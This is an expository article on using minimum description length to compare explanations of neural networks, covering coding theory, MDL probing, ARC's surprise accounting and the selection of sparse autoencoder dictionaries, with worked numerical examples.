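Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explains the trade-off with points on a graph. A straight line takes only two numbers to state but may miss most of the points widely, and the description must also include the size of each miss. A curve with as many coefficients as there are points misses none of them, but it takes as many numbers to state as the points themselves. The curve that gives the shortest total description usually lies between these extremes.

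Now take two accounts of a network that answers yes or no. Account A takes 40 bits to state and is wrong on 5% of inputs. Account B takes 300 bits and is never wrong. The receiver has the inputs and wants the network's answers. After stating an account, the sender transmits the number of errors $k$ among the $n$ inputs, then their positions. With only two possible answers, naming an input where the account fails also corrects it. The corrections take

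$$\log_2(n+1) + \log_2\binom{n}{k}$$

bits, because there are $n+1$ possible error counts and $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to place $k$ errors.

| Inputs | Account | Statement | Number of errors | Positions | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A | 40 | 7 | 26 | 73 |
| 100 | B | 300 | 7 | 0 | 307 |
| 1,000 | A | 40 | 10 | 282 | 332 |
| 1,000 | B | 300 | 10 | 0 | 310 |

A is far shorter on 100 inputs, but B is shorter on 1,000. The sender sends the statement once, while the errors add a little under 0.3 bits per input, so the totals cross at around 920 inputs. The network and the two explanations are the same in both halves of the table.

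### Bits and probabilities

The positions of the errors could also have been priced another way, by asking how probable account A makes them. Code lengths and probabilities are interchangeable, for the following reason. A receiver who reads a stream of bits has to know where each codeword ends, so no codeword may be the beginning of another. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet this condition. Choosing 0 rules out every other codeword that begins with 0, which is half of all possible strings. Choosing 10 uses up another quarter, and 110 and 111 use up an eighth each, after which nothing is left. In general, a codeword of length $\ell$ uses up a share $2^{-\ell}$, and the shares cannot add up to more than 1:

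$$\sum_x 2^{-\ell(x)} \le 1$$

Kraft's inequality implies that every code implicitly assigns probabilities, with shorter codewords for more probable outcomes. Conversely, given any probability distribution $Q$, one can build a code that uses $-\log_2 Q(x)$ bits for $x$, to within one bit.

For a hypothesis that assigns probabilities to the data, Grünwald therefore sees only one reasonable choice, $L(D \mid H) = -\log_2 P(D \mid H)$. If account A includes the claim that its algorithm matches the network 95% of the time, each match takes $\log_2(1/0.95)$, or about 0.07 bits, and each error takes $\log_2(1/0.05)$, or about 4.3 bits. One hundred inputs with five errors take 28.6 bits in total. An account presented as exact gives every error a probability of zero, so a single error makes the description infinitely long. An approximate explanation therefore needs to include a statement of how often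 it fails.

The same equivalence applies to the hypotheses, so spending 40 bits on A and 300 on B amounts to treating A as $2^{260}$ times as probable as B before seeing any data. Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026), in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*, point out that the hypothesis with the shortest two-part message is also the one that a Bayesian with those priors would consider most probable after seeing the data. A researcher who chooses a code for explanations therefore also chooses their prior probabilities, knowingly or not. Grünwald regards this as the weak point of the two-part code, because the same hypothesis can have a very long description under one code and a short one under another.

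Statisticians have partly solved this problem. In what Grünwald calls refined MDL, the sender encodes the data with one code for a whole family of hypotheses, without specifying any one member. The description length is then the misfit of the family's best member plus the family's parametric complexity, which measures how many distinguishable patterns the family can fit. Parametric complexity does not depend on how the family is written down, and it measures flexibility better than the number of free parameters does. Grünwald describes an experiment with two formulas for how perceived brightness depends on light intensity, $y = ax^b$ and $y = a\ln(x+b)$, each with two free parameters. The experimenters repeatedly generated four noisy points from the second formula and fitted both formulas to them. The first formula fitted better in 67% of the trials, even though the data came from the second.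 An alignment map with few parameters could likewise be more flexible than its parameter count suggests.

The repair works for a finite list of well-behaved parametric families. The possible algorithms for a network do not form such a list, so anyone comparing them still has to choose a code for them.

### Learning instead of stating

Prequential coding (short for "predictive sequential") avoids stating a hypothesis at all. Suppose Alice has some inputs and their labels, and Bob has only the inputs. Both start with the same untrained model and have agreed on a training procedure. Alice encodes the first label using the model's current prediction, Bob decodes it, and both update their models on that example in exactly the same way. They continue through the data, and the total is

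$$L_{\text{preq}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $\theta_{i-1}$ stands for the model's parameters after $i-1$ examples. At the end Bob has the labels and the trained model, although Alice never sent a parameter.

Suppose Alice and Bob know account A's algorithm but not its error rate. Before each input, they estimate the chance of an error as $(\text{errors so far} + 1)/(\text{inputs so far} + 2)$. With five errors in 100 inputs, encoding the errors takes 32.8 bits in total, whatever order they come in. The two-part code used exactly as many bits for their number and positions. Someone who had known the 5% rate from the start would have needed 28.6 bits, so learning it took 4.2 bits.

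In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) call this gap the regret and treat it as the model's implicit description length. They prefer it to a two-part code for networks because the length of a two-part code depends on how precisely the weights are stated. The description length of an alignment map can also vary widely with how the map is described. Stated in full at 8 bits per parameter, the rotation of a 768-wide layer takes about 2.4 million bits. But if each of two variables occupies a single direction, the swaps depend only on those two directions, so the same map can be described with 1,533 numbers, or about 12,000 bits.

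The regret depends in turn on whether one judges the final model on the old data or on new data. Suppose the labels are coin flips and a network memorises all $n$ of them. Alice needs about $n$ bits to send the labels, since nothing helps her predict the next one, but the finished network can reproduce them with no further bits, so the regret is about $n$ bits. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts the number of bits the final model needs for fresh examples. New coin flips still take at least one bit each on average, and nothing the network memorised helps predict them, so the excess is near zero. It can be negative if memorising has made the network overconfident.

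### The shortest program and its constant

All these lengths depend on the code used. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently found a measure that seems to avoid this dependence. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it and stops. Grünwald compares three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second came from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but is otherwise random, and a good program for printing it is about 7,200 bits long.

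Program length depends on the programming language, but only up to a point. For any two general-purpose languages $P$ and $Q$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every object $x$,

$$|K_P(x) - K_Q(x)| \le c$$

This is the invariance theorem. It holds because a programmer working in $Q$ can write an interpreter for $P$ and then append the short $P$ program. The interpreter has the same length for every $x$.

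For a file of a million bits, an interpreter of 500 bits hardly matters. For accounts of 40 and 300 bits, it can reverse the order, since the theorem allows a language in which B is the shorter one. The effect is visible even in the two algorithms of the four-unit XOR network, the lone-1 algorithm and "at least one, but not both":

$$(x_1 \text{ and not } x_2) \text{ or } (x_2 \text{ and not } x_1) \qquad\qquad (x_1 \text{ or } x_2) \text{ and not } (x_1 \text{ and } x_2)$$

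With "and", "or" and "not" as the basic operations, the lone-1 algorithm takes five operations and its rival takes four. With "or" and "but not" as the basic operations, the lone-1 algorithm takes three and its rival takes four, because the rival has to build "and" from two uses of "but not". Which algorithm is simpler therefore depends on the choice of language, and nothing about the network favours either language.

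More data would settle this only if the two accounts made errors at different rates. The difference in $L(D \mid H)$ would then grow with the number of inputs and eventually outweigh any constant. If both are exact, or their errors take the same number of bits to correct, that difference stays at zero however many inputs are added, and the comparison depends only on the lengths of the two statements. So the choice of language matters most for explanations that tie on every test, which are the cases simplicity was brought in to resolve.

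Another, more practical drawback of Kolmogorov complexity is that no program can compute it for every object. Researchers therefore use more limited codes whose lengths they can calculate, although these will miss some regularities.

### Applying the code to a network

When a researcher explains a network, the data are its outputs, its inner activations or its responses to interventions, depending on which behaviour the researcher chooses to explain. The message consists of the algorithm, the alignment map and the corrections.

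The XOR network is small enough that we can count the bits. Its 32 interchange interventions are the data, each number takes 8 bits, and naming one of four units takes 2 bits. Each algorithm takes perhaps 20 bits in a plain code, give or take a few depending on the choice of operations.

| Account | Algorithm | Map or weights | Corrections | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone 1, at $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 20 | 4 | 25 (6 errors) | 49 |
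| At least one but not both, at $h_3$ and $h_4$ | 20 | 4 | 14 (2 errors) | 38 |
| Either algorithm, with the lookup-table map | 20 | 256 | 5 (no errors) | 281 |
| The network's own weights | none | 104 | 5 (no errors) | 109 |

With the map included, the lookup table takes more than twice as many bits to describe as the network's own weights. But the shortest message comes from an explanation that covers only one of the network's two routes. Its two wrong predictions add 14 bits, and 32 swaps are too few for the full formula's accuracy to make up for its 104 bits.

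A researcher can run the network on as many inputs as the computing budget allows, so $n$ is a choice here, whereas in ordinary statistics it is a fact about the world. The choice matters a great deal because, as $n$ grows, an exact account of any fixed length eventually gives a shorter message than an account that keeps making errors. This is true even of the list of weights, the least useful exact account. If a network's weights take a billion bits and a short account errs on 5% of yes-or-no answers, the list of weights gives the shorter message after about 3.5 billion inputs. A researcher who counts too few inputs will therefore end up with a crude sketch, while counting enough of them leads back to the list of weights.

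Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, avoid the sum altogether. They argue that a fully known network has no noise for the hypothesis to average out, so the two terms can be separated. The researcher fixes how much error is acceptable and then looks for the shortest explanation within that limit:

$$\min_H L(H) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{error}(H) \le \epsilon$$

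Engineers call this a rate-distortion problem, and they face it when looking for the smallest image file that still looks acceptable. In the yes-or-no example, we choose account A if $\epsilon$ is 5% or more, and B otherwise. The choice no longer depends on the number of inputs, but it does depend on the tolerance and on which inputs we use to measure the error. If A fails on 5% of a specially designed test set but on only 0.1% of everyday text, then with a tolerance of 1% we choose A for everyday text and B for the test set. The constraint makes the researcher's judgement easier to see, since a reader can look up $\epsilon$ and disagree with it.

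Gauderis and colleagues also require that someone could rebuild each part of the model from its explanation to within the tolerance $\epsilon$. A limit on the final output alone would admit an explanation that gets the answers right by steps the model doesn't use. The requirement also excludes empty descriptions such as "a mathematical function", which are true of every part.

### Wiring, parts and interpretation

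The remaining difficulty is to measure the length of an explanation that consists partly of human concepts, for which nobody has an agreed code. Gauderis and colleagues get around this by pricing the route to the explanation. They draw a model as boxes joined by wires, where each box is a part that computes something, and define the compositional description length as

$$L(\text{wiring}) + \sum_{f} L(f) + L(\text{interpretation})$$

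The sum runs over the parts $f$. The terms for the wiring and the parts make up the representation complexity, which a program can calculate. The last term, interpretation complexity, is the description length of the rule that translates what each part does into terms a person understands. An unrestricted alignment map would make this term large.

Their example is a linear classifier that takes 64 input features and scores two animals and two colours. Each parameter costs 8 bits and each box or wire costs 16. They compare three ways of drawing it:

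| Drawing | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box with all the weights | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Three boxes, colour part also reads the animal pathway | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Three boxes, the two pathways separate | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

Redrawing the model in smaller parts, without changing what it computes, shortened the description. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the bit values they assign are naive, and say that which description is shorter matters more than the exact values. The separated drawing has a shorter description than the single box as long as each box or wire adds less than about 75 bits. It has a shorter description than the entangled drawing whatever the bit values, because it has fewer of every element counted.

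But the separated drawing is not the shortest. Its animal pathway has two boxes in a row, one that reduces 32 features to 4 numbers and one that turns the 4 numbers into 2 scores. In a linear model we can multiply them into one box with 64 parameters instead of 136, which also removes a wire and brings the total down to 1,136 bits. The scores are the same, but the drawing no longer shows the 4 intermediate numbers, which the network does compute. If the tolerance applies only to the whole model, we would choose this shorter drawing even though it omits a step of the mechanism. We would have to reject it if every part of the original must have a counterpart.

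Gauderis and colleagues prove that the compositional description length is an upper bound on the length of the shortest description of the explanation. The wiring and the parts are enough to assemble the model, so the model's description is no longer than theirs combined. Adding the interpretation rule is enough to produce the explanation, so the explanation's description is no longer than those of the model and the rule combined. If description length is measured by the shortest program, both steps hold only up to a small constant for the instructions that do the combining, which the stated inequality leaves out.

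An upper bound is useful because a researcher can calculate at least part of it and try to lower it, but it cannot rank two explanations. When the bound falls from 1,824 to 1,744 bits, the shortest description of the explanation may be far shorter than either figure and may not have changed.

The parsimony criterion is about the bound itself. A redrawn model has a shorter or equal compositional description length if and only if

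$$\text{fall in representation complexity} \;\ge\; \text{rise in interpretation complexity}$$

This follows from rearranging the definition, so it is certain but adds no information about networks. In practice, researchers can calculate the left side but have no agreed way to measure the right. In the classifier example, Gauderis and colleagues argue that separating colour from animals doesn't make the parts harder to interpret, which is plausible but not a measurement. More generally, they suggest that compression and human understanding tend to go together. They call the underlying principle a conjecture, although they show that a code chosen to rank models by interpretability would satisfy the criterion automatically.

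### Description length as a test of probes

Researchers had already used bits to measure probes, which are interpretation rules that read properties off a network's activations. A probe's accuracy can mislead, since a powerful probe may learn the property by itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations.

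They calculated this in two ways. One is a variational code, a two-part code in which the sender transmits each of the probe's weights only as precisely as the task requires. Its length is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_{i}\log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights agreed in advance, $\beta$ is the distribution after training, and the first term (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them) is the cost of the probe. The other is a prequential code. They trained the probe on 0.1% of the data, used it to encode the labels up to 0.2%, retrained it on those, and continued until they had sent everything.

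Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo, a language model from 2018, using a control devised by other researchers. The real task was to label each word with its part of speech. In the control task, each distinct word received a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the vocabulary.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Prequential code, real (kilobits) | Prequential code, random (kilobits) |
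|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

The activations at layer 0 encode the real labels better than the random ones when judged by code length, but worse when judged by accuracy. The code for the random labels was longer because the probe needed many more examples to learn them. The variational code, which trims unneeded units during training, gave similar figures and showed that the extra bits went to describing a larger probe. The probe's last two layers began with 1,000 units each and shrank to 33 and 49 for the real labels, but only to 214 and 137 for the random ones. Across ten probe sizes, accuracy at layer 0 was higher for the random labels in eight, while the code was always shorter for the real ones.

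Their other control replaced the weights above layer 0 with random ones but kept the trained word embeddings. Description length separated this control from the trained model less clearly. Encoding part-of-speech labels took 192 kilobits with layer 1 of the trained model and 294 with the random version. The two codes gave opposite results for layer 2 on the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. Under the prequential code, the trained model needed 55 kilobits and the random version 65, but under the variational code the figures were 56.8 and 54.3. Description length is much better than accuracy at exposing a probe that memorises, but small differences can depend on the code.

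The description length of the labels given the activations measures how easily someone can extract a property from a layer. The network may never use that property, so this length does not measure the complexity of a mechanism.

### Surprise accounting

The XOR example priced an account by how well it predicts the network. But a short description of behaviour need not contain any mechanism. Imagine a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that outputs TRUE in all 256 cases. The shortest hypothesis about those outputs is "always TRUE", which costs next to nothing and leaves open why this circuit behaves that way. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of making AI systems safe, has a way of counting bits for that second question. In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), the circuit is given for free, and the quantity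 to minimise is

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

The first term covers the features of the circuit that are identified as coincidences in the explanation, and adds one bit for each choice between two equally likely options. The second term measures how improbable the behaviour is given those features.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its two halves share the same eight inputs and meet in a final gate. Without any explanation, each of the 256 outputs could be TRUE or FALSE, so describing them takes 256 bits. The final gate is an OR, which gives TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Stating this takes 1 bit and leaves $256\log_2(1/0.75)$, or 106.25 bits, for a total of 107.25.

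The NOT gates of the two halves are also related, because where one half negates a circuit input, the other does not, and deeper in the circuit their NOT gates match. Stating this takes 15 bits, one for each pair of corresponding connections, and raises the probability of TRUE only slightly, to 78%. The total barely improves, to 107.17 bits. Finally, wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate, which takes another 7 bits to state. The bottom half must then always give the opposite answer to the top half, so one of them is always TRUE. This brings the total down to 23 bits, with nothing left to explain.

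The pattern of NOT gates by itself shortened the description by only 0.08 bits, but the 23-bit explanation depends on it. A researcher who added one observation at a time, and kept only those that clearly shortened the description, could easily have stopped at 107 bits. Any search that shortens a description step by step has this problem.

Surprise accounting also has a rule for when to stop searching. ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour, which can be counted here because someone who built the circuit by copying and negating one half made a known number of choices. If the two numbers match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. By the same reasoning, a lookup table is an acceptable explanation of memorised facts if no account with less surprise exists. The surprise values depend on the background against which features count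 as coincidences, here a circuit whose gates are independent coin flips.

In later work, ARC's *AlgZoo* applies the method to trained recurrent networks. These read a sequence one number at a time, updating a small internal state, and their task is to find the position of the second-largest number. The smallest reads two numbers, has 10 parameters and errs about once in 13,000 attempts. ARC worked out its behaviour region by region and counted about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of its parameters, 4 for comparisons between coefficients, and 22 for two pairs of coefficients that had to agree to within one part in 2,048. ARC defines full understanding as a total no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network, and judges that 40 bits plausibly meets this standard. Nobody measured the optimisation directly, so the judgement rests on an argument that training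 had to make the paired coefficients nearly equal.

The same region-by-region method would fail on deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially and the explanation would soon need more bits than the weights. ARC believes it more or less understands a network with 32 parameters, but it does not understand one with 432, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers 95.3% of the time. The team identified what several of the larger network's 16 internal units compute and used this to build by hand a 22-unit network that is right 99% of the time. But they could not match most of the trained network's units to those of the hand-built one, or derive the trained network's accuracy from what they knew. ARC now concentrates on a different measure, which it considers easier to satisfy. This measure is how close an estimate of accuracy derived from the network's structure comes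 to the true value, compared with an estimate from random sampling that uses the same amount of computation.

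## How does description length choose between feature dictionaries?

ARC's circuits are small enough for a person to explain by hand, but for a layer of a language model, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to propose the parts of the explanation. The SAE learns a dictionary of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. Depending on the training settings, the same layer can yield a dictionary with a thousand entries or one with a million, and the two will describe the same activation differently. Most researchers have compared dictionaries by reconstruction error and L0 (active entries per input). Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed replacing L0 with description length.

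### From an activation to a short list

Language models appear to represent many more concepts than a layer has units. They seem to do this by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap slightly. A single unit then responds to several unrelated things, and an SAE is an attempt to recover the separate directions. It processes an activation vector $x$ (768 numbers in GPT-2 small) in two steps:

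$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder subtracts a fixed offset from $x$ and scores how strongly each of the $D$ dictionary entries is present. The function $\sigma$ then sets most scores to zero, in some versions by keeping only a chosen number of the highest. The decoder stores one vector of 768 numbers for each entry. It multiplies each vector by its entry's score, sums the results and adds the offset back. The output $\hat{x}$ approximates the 768 numbers in $x$ using only a few dozen entry numbers and their scores. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, often with a penalty for many active entries.

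Suppose we fix the acceptable error and look for the dictionary with the lowest L0. A larger dictionary can hold more specialised entries, so a single entry for "red car" can replace one for "red" and one for "car". L0 therefore tends to fall as the dictionary grows, and it includes no penalty for the dictionary's size. In the limit, the dictionary has one entry for every activation in the dataset. It then has no error and an L0 of 1, the lowest possible, but it is only a copy of the data.

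### Counting the bits

Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the SAE as a two-part code. The sender transmits the decoder once, then a list of active entries for each activation. Naming one of $D$ entries takes $\log_2 D$ bits and stating its value takes $B$ bits, so the description length per activation is

$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

This is roughly an upper bound. Naming the entries one after another also transmits their order, which the receiver doesn't need. With 65 active entries, leaving out the order saves about 300 bits. A better code would also give frequent entries shorter names.

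They applied the bound to a published dictionary for GPT-2 and to two extreme cases, allowing 7 bits per value. The figures are per token, which is a word or part of a word.

| Description | Active numbers | Dictionary size | Published bits | Bits by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dictionary | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| Raw activations | 768 | none | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| One entry per possible 128-token sequence | 1 | $50{,}257^{128}$ | 13,993 | 2,006 |

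The published figure in the last row does not follow from the bound. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so naming one sequence of 128 tokens takes $128 \times \log_2 50{,}257$, or about 1,999 bits, and adding 7 bits for the value gives 2,006. The published 13,993 is $7 \times 1{,}999$, which seems to come from multiplying by $B$ where the bound adds it. With the corrected figure, the ordinary dictionary still has the shortest description, but the two extremes swap ranks, and the ordinary dictionary's advantage over the one-entry dictionary falls from a factor of ten to a factor of 1.4.

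That advantage also depends on leaving out the bits needed to correct the ordinary dictionary's errors. Ayonrinde and colleagues note that the comparison is slightly unfair, because the ordinary dictionary accounts for only 93% of the variance in the activations while the other two descriptions are exact. Correcting each of the 768 numbers with one extra bit would bring the ordinary dictionary's total to 2,173 bits, more than the 2,006 of the one-entry dictionary.

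The bound also omits the bits needed to send the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave them out because the sender transmits the decoder only once, however large the dataset. This is reasonable for a dictionary of 25,000 entries, which at 8 bits per number adds about 0.15 bits per token over a billion tokens. It is not reasonable for a dictionary that grows with the data. If we store one entry for each of a billion activations, the bound is only 37 bits per token, far below 1,405, but the dictionary adds 6,144 bits per token because it contains every activation in full.

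Within the range that people use, the bound implies that doubling a dictionary adds one bit to each feature's name, so the description gets shorter only if L0 falls from 65 to 62 or less. Researchers sometimes adjust L0 for width by dividing it by the dictionary size. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how the output layers of language models develop during training, reports this density on the grounds that raw L0 is not comparable across widths. But density overcorrects, because doubling the dictionary at the same L0 halves the density while making the description longer.

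### Strokes, dots and whole digits

The bound is only a rough guide, so Ayonrinde and colleagues measured the description lengths in their experiment. They trained SAEs of different widths and sparsities on the MNIST digits and kept only settings that reached the same error on test images. They then rounded the active values as coarsely as they could without noticeably changing the error, which left about 5 bits per value. From the rounded values they computed the entropy of each entry, which is the average number of bits the best code needs to transmit it. The description length is the sum of these entropies, and the criterion selects the SAE with the smallest sum.

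Narrow dictionaries with a high L0 had long descriptions because most of the bits went to stating the many active values, and the length grew in proportion to L0. Their features were dots and small fragments that could belong to almost any digit. Very wide dictionaries with a low L0 also had long descriptions, because naming the active entries took many bits. Their features looked like whole digits from the dataset. Dictionaries between these extremes had the shortest descriptions, and their features were pen strokes that many digits share.

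The bound penalises both extremes, so a minimum somewhere in the middle is expected. More interestingly, the minimum fell where the features looked like sensible parts of a digit. But the researchers judged this by looking at a sample of features, and nobody knows the correct parts of a handwritten 4. The dictionary also described images, so the experiment didn't test whether the dictionary that gives the shortest description matches anything a network computes. Earlier work cited by Ayonrinde and colleagues provides somewhat better evidence. Bricken and colleagues used synthetic data and found dips in entropy at dictionary sizes that matched the true number of features.

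### When splitting a feature pays

A larger dictionary often has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature. Researchers call this feature splitting. Only some splits add a useful distinction. One SAE, for example, learned dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts.

Ayonrinde and colleagues use a small model to work out when splitting shortens the description. Two concepts, A and B, are each either present or absent, and the activation is the sum of the vectors for those present. One dictionary has an entry for A and an entry for B. The split dictionary has three entries, "A without B", "B without A" and "both", and the vector for "both" is the sum of the other two. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly. An entry that is active with probability $p$ takes

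$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits on average. Say that A and B are each present 10% of the time.

| A and B together | Dictionary | L0 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time (independent) | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 1% of the time (independent) | split | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 8% of the time | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 8% of the time | split | 0.12 | 0.685 |

If we minimise L0, we always split, because one entry replaces two whenever A and B occur together. If we minimise bits, we keep A and B apart when they are independent and split when they usually occur together. The break-even point is when they occur together about 2.5% of the time, which is two and a half times as often as chance would produce.

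This improves on L0, which would add an entry for every combination that ever occurs. But the choice depends only on how often A and B occur together in the data. Even if a network detected A and B with separate machinery and used them for different purposes, the split dictionary would still have the shorter description whenever A and B occurred together often enough in the training text.

### Why code the features separately?

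The figures in the table come from coding each entry separately. A joint code would use the fact that "A without B" and "both" are never active together. In either dictionary, the active entries show which of four situations holds: neither concept, only A, only B, or both. A joint code therefore has the same length for both dictionaries, 0.938 bits in the independent case and 0.680 bits when A and B occur together 8% of the time.

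The reason is a general identity. If $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the values of the entries, then

$$\sum_i H(z_i) = H(z_1, \dots, z_n) + C$$

where $C$ measures how much the entries depend on one another and is zero only if they are independent. The same principle applies outside SAEs. *BitSparse* (2026), a paper on storing a network's activations compactly, notes that correlations between positions can only lower the entropy. When two dictionaries carry exactly the same information, the joint term is the same for both, so the separate code is shorter for the dictionary whose entries are closer to independent. In the splitting example, this is all that description length measures.

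Ayonrinde and colleagues have a reason for coding features separately, which they call independent additivity. An explanation $e$ has this property if

$$e\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big) \approx \sum_i e(z_i)$$

We can understand each feature by itself and then combine what we learn. If the features' meanings depended on which others were active, nobody could interpret them, because a dictionary with $D$ entries has about $D^2/2$ pairs, or over 300 million for 25,000 entries. A short code that relies on interactions between features would therefore be no use to a human reader.

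That is a good argument about readers, but it gives no reason to think that the network treats its features separately. The rule could also be defended if the concepts behind the activations occurred independently, since the dictionary with independent entries would then match them, but concepts in text are rarely independent.

Ayonrinde and colleagues relax the rule for concepts that form a hierarchy. All birds are animals, so an ordinary SAE that minimises L0 learns one entry for "bird" and another for "animal that isn't a bird", which are never active together. They instead use a tree, in which the sender first states whether "animal" is active and, only if it is, states whether "bird" is too. Suppose 10% of inputs mention an animal and 4% mention a bird. The tree has a higher L0 than the ordinary dictionary (0.14 compared with 0.10) but takes slightly fewer bits (0.566 compared with 0.570).

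The tree always has the shorter description, but only because its code uses the dependence between the two entries. The ordinary dictionary would also take 0.566 bits if its code used the fact that its entries are mutually exclusive. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that people can understand a small tree as a unit, so only separate trees need separate codes. This is plausible for animals and birds, but someone then has to decide how large a unit may be, and a large enough unit amounts to full joint coding.

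### Finding features and naming them

Once a researcher has chosen an SAE's dictionary, a person or a language model labels each entry by looking at the inputs on which it is active. The description length measures how compactly the entries describe activations and doesn't include the labels. Researchers therefore choose features by one criterion and label them by another, and the two can conflict. When A and B occur together 8% of the time, for example, the split dictionary takes fewer bits, but its labels are longer because "A without B" is more complicated than "A". Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge in a note that they treat activations and feature vectors as the explanation, although an interpretation step should follow. The missing label term corresponds to the interpretation complexity in Gauderis and colleagues' formula.

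Labels can also differ when the dictionary stays the same. Suppose it contains the vectors $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3 = f_2 - 3f_1$. Then

$$f_1 + f_2 = 4f_1 + f_3$$

so two lists of two entries describe the same activation exactly, and L0 can't choose between them. A reader who sees the labels of $f_1$ and $f_2$ may come away with a different idea of the activation from one who sees the labels of $f_1$ and $f_3$. Description length does separate them if $f_1$ is usually near 1 and rarely near 4. If those values occur half the time and one time in 64, they take 1 bit and 6 bits, and if $f_2$ and $f_3$ take equally many bits, the first list is shorter.

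*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging interpretability work by the standards philosophers apply to scientific theories, counts this as one of three problems that description length solves for SAEs, along with unwanted splitting and the choice of width. "Solves" seems too strong, because the splitting decision depends on separate coding and the choice of width depends on how much error one accepts. The framework leaves open whether SAE features are causally relevant to the model's behaviour.

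### What happens when L0 is wrong

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) give the clearest evidence against L0 as a measure of quality in *Sparse but Wrong*. They generated activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained SAEs with L0 set to 5, 11 and 18. At 11, the SAE recovered the true features. At 18, many entries were right and others were mixtures. At 5, mixing affected every entry, because the SAE had blended features that tend to occur together and subtracted features that tend not to. In an example with five features, they started the SAE at the correct solution but set L0 slightly too low, at 1.8 instead of 2, and training moved the SAE away from that solution.

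The SAE mixes features because doing so lowers its error. When each dictionary could use only five entries, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had 4.88. A researcher who compared their errors at equal L0 would therefore discard the correct dictionary.

Description length doesn't automatically avoid this mistake. Suppose we accept any error below 3. With 7 bits per value and 50 entries, the bound gives about 63 bits for the mixed dictionary. The correct one needs at least a sixth active entry to bring its error below 3, so it takes 76 bits or more, and we would choose the mixed dictionary. With a tolerance close to zero, five active entries are too few, and of the three trained SAEs the correct one has the shortest description that passes. We can't use a tolerance that strict for language models, because even good SAEs leave a noticeable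 part of the activations unexplained.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained SAEs with 32,768 entries on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, and tested how well a few entries could detect known properties of text across more than 100 tasks. Because performance peaked at an L0 of around 200 and many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, they infer that most SAEs in use are too sparse. This test is indirect and has the same limitation as probes. By the bound, an L0 of 200 takes about 4,400 bits per token and an L0 of 50 takes 1,100, so description length would favour the denser dictionary only if the error tolerance ruled out the sparser one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the description-length method can't choose L0 at a fixed width, because it compares SAEs of nearly equal error, and at a fixed width the error changes with L0.

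Description length, like L0, can favour entries that mix concepts that often occur together. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, prove that requiring each entry to stand for one concept can raise the L0 or the error that an SAE needs, but never lower them. The size of the increase depends on how often the concepts co-occur. Suppose the earlier pair, A and B, occur together 8% of the time and the dictionary has room for one entry. An entry for A has an L0 of 0.10 and an average squared error of 0.10, because it misses B whenever B occurs. An entry for "both" has an L0 of 0.08 and an error of 0.04. It also takes fewer bits, 0.402 against 0.469, so minimising description length would lead to the mixed entry too.

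Mencattini and colleagues used their theory to derive conditions that any measure of mixing should meet, then tested common measures against them on SAEs for Gemma and GPT-2. None clearly met the conditions, and scores based on labels written by language models did worse than much simpler measures. That makes it hard to choose between dictionaries by comparing how easy their features are to label.

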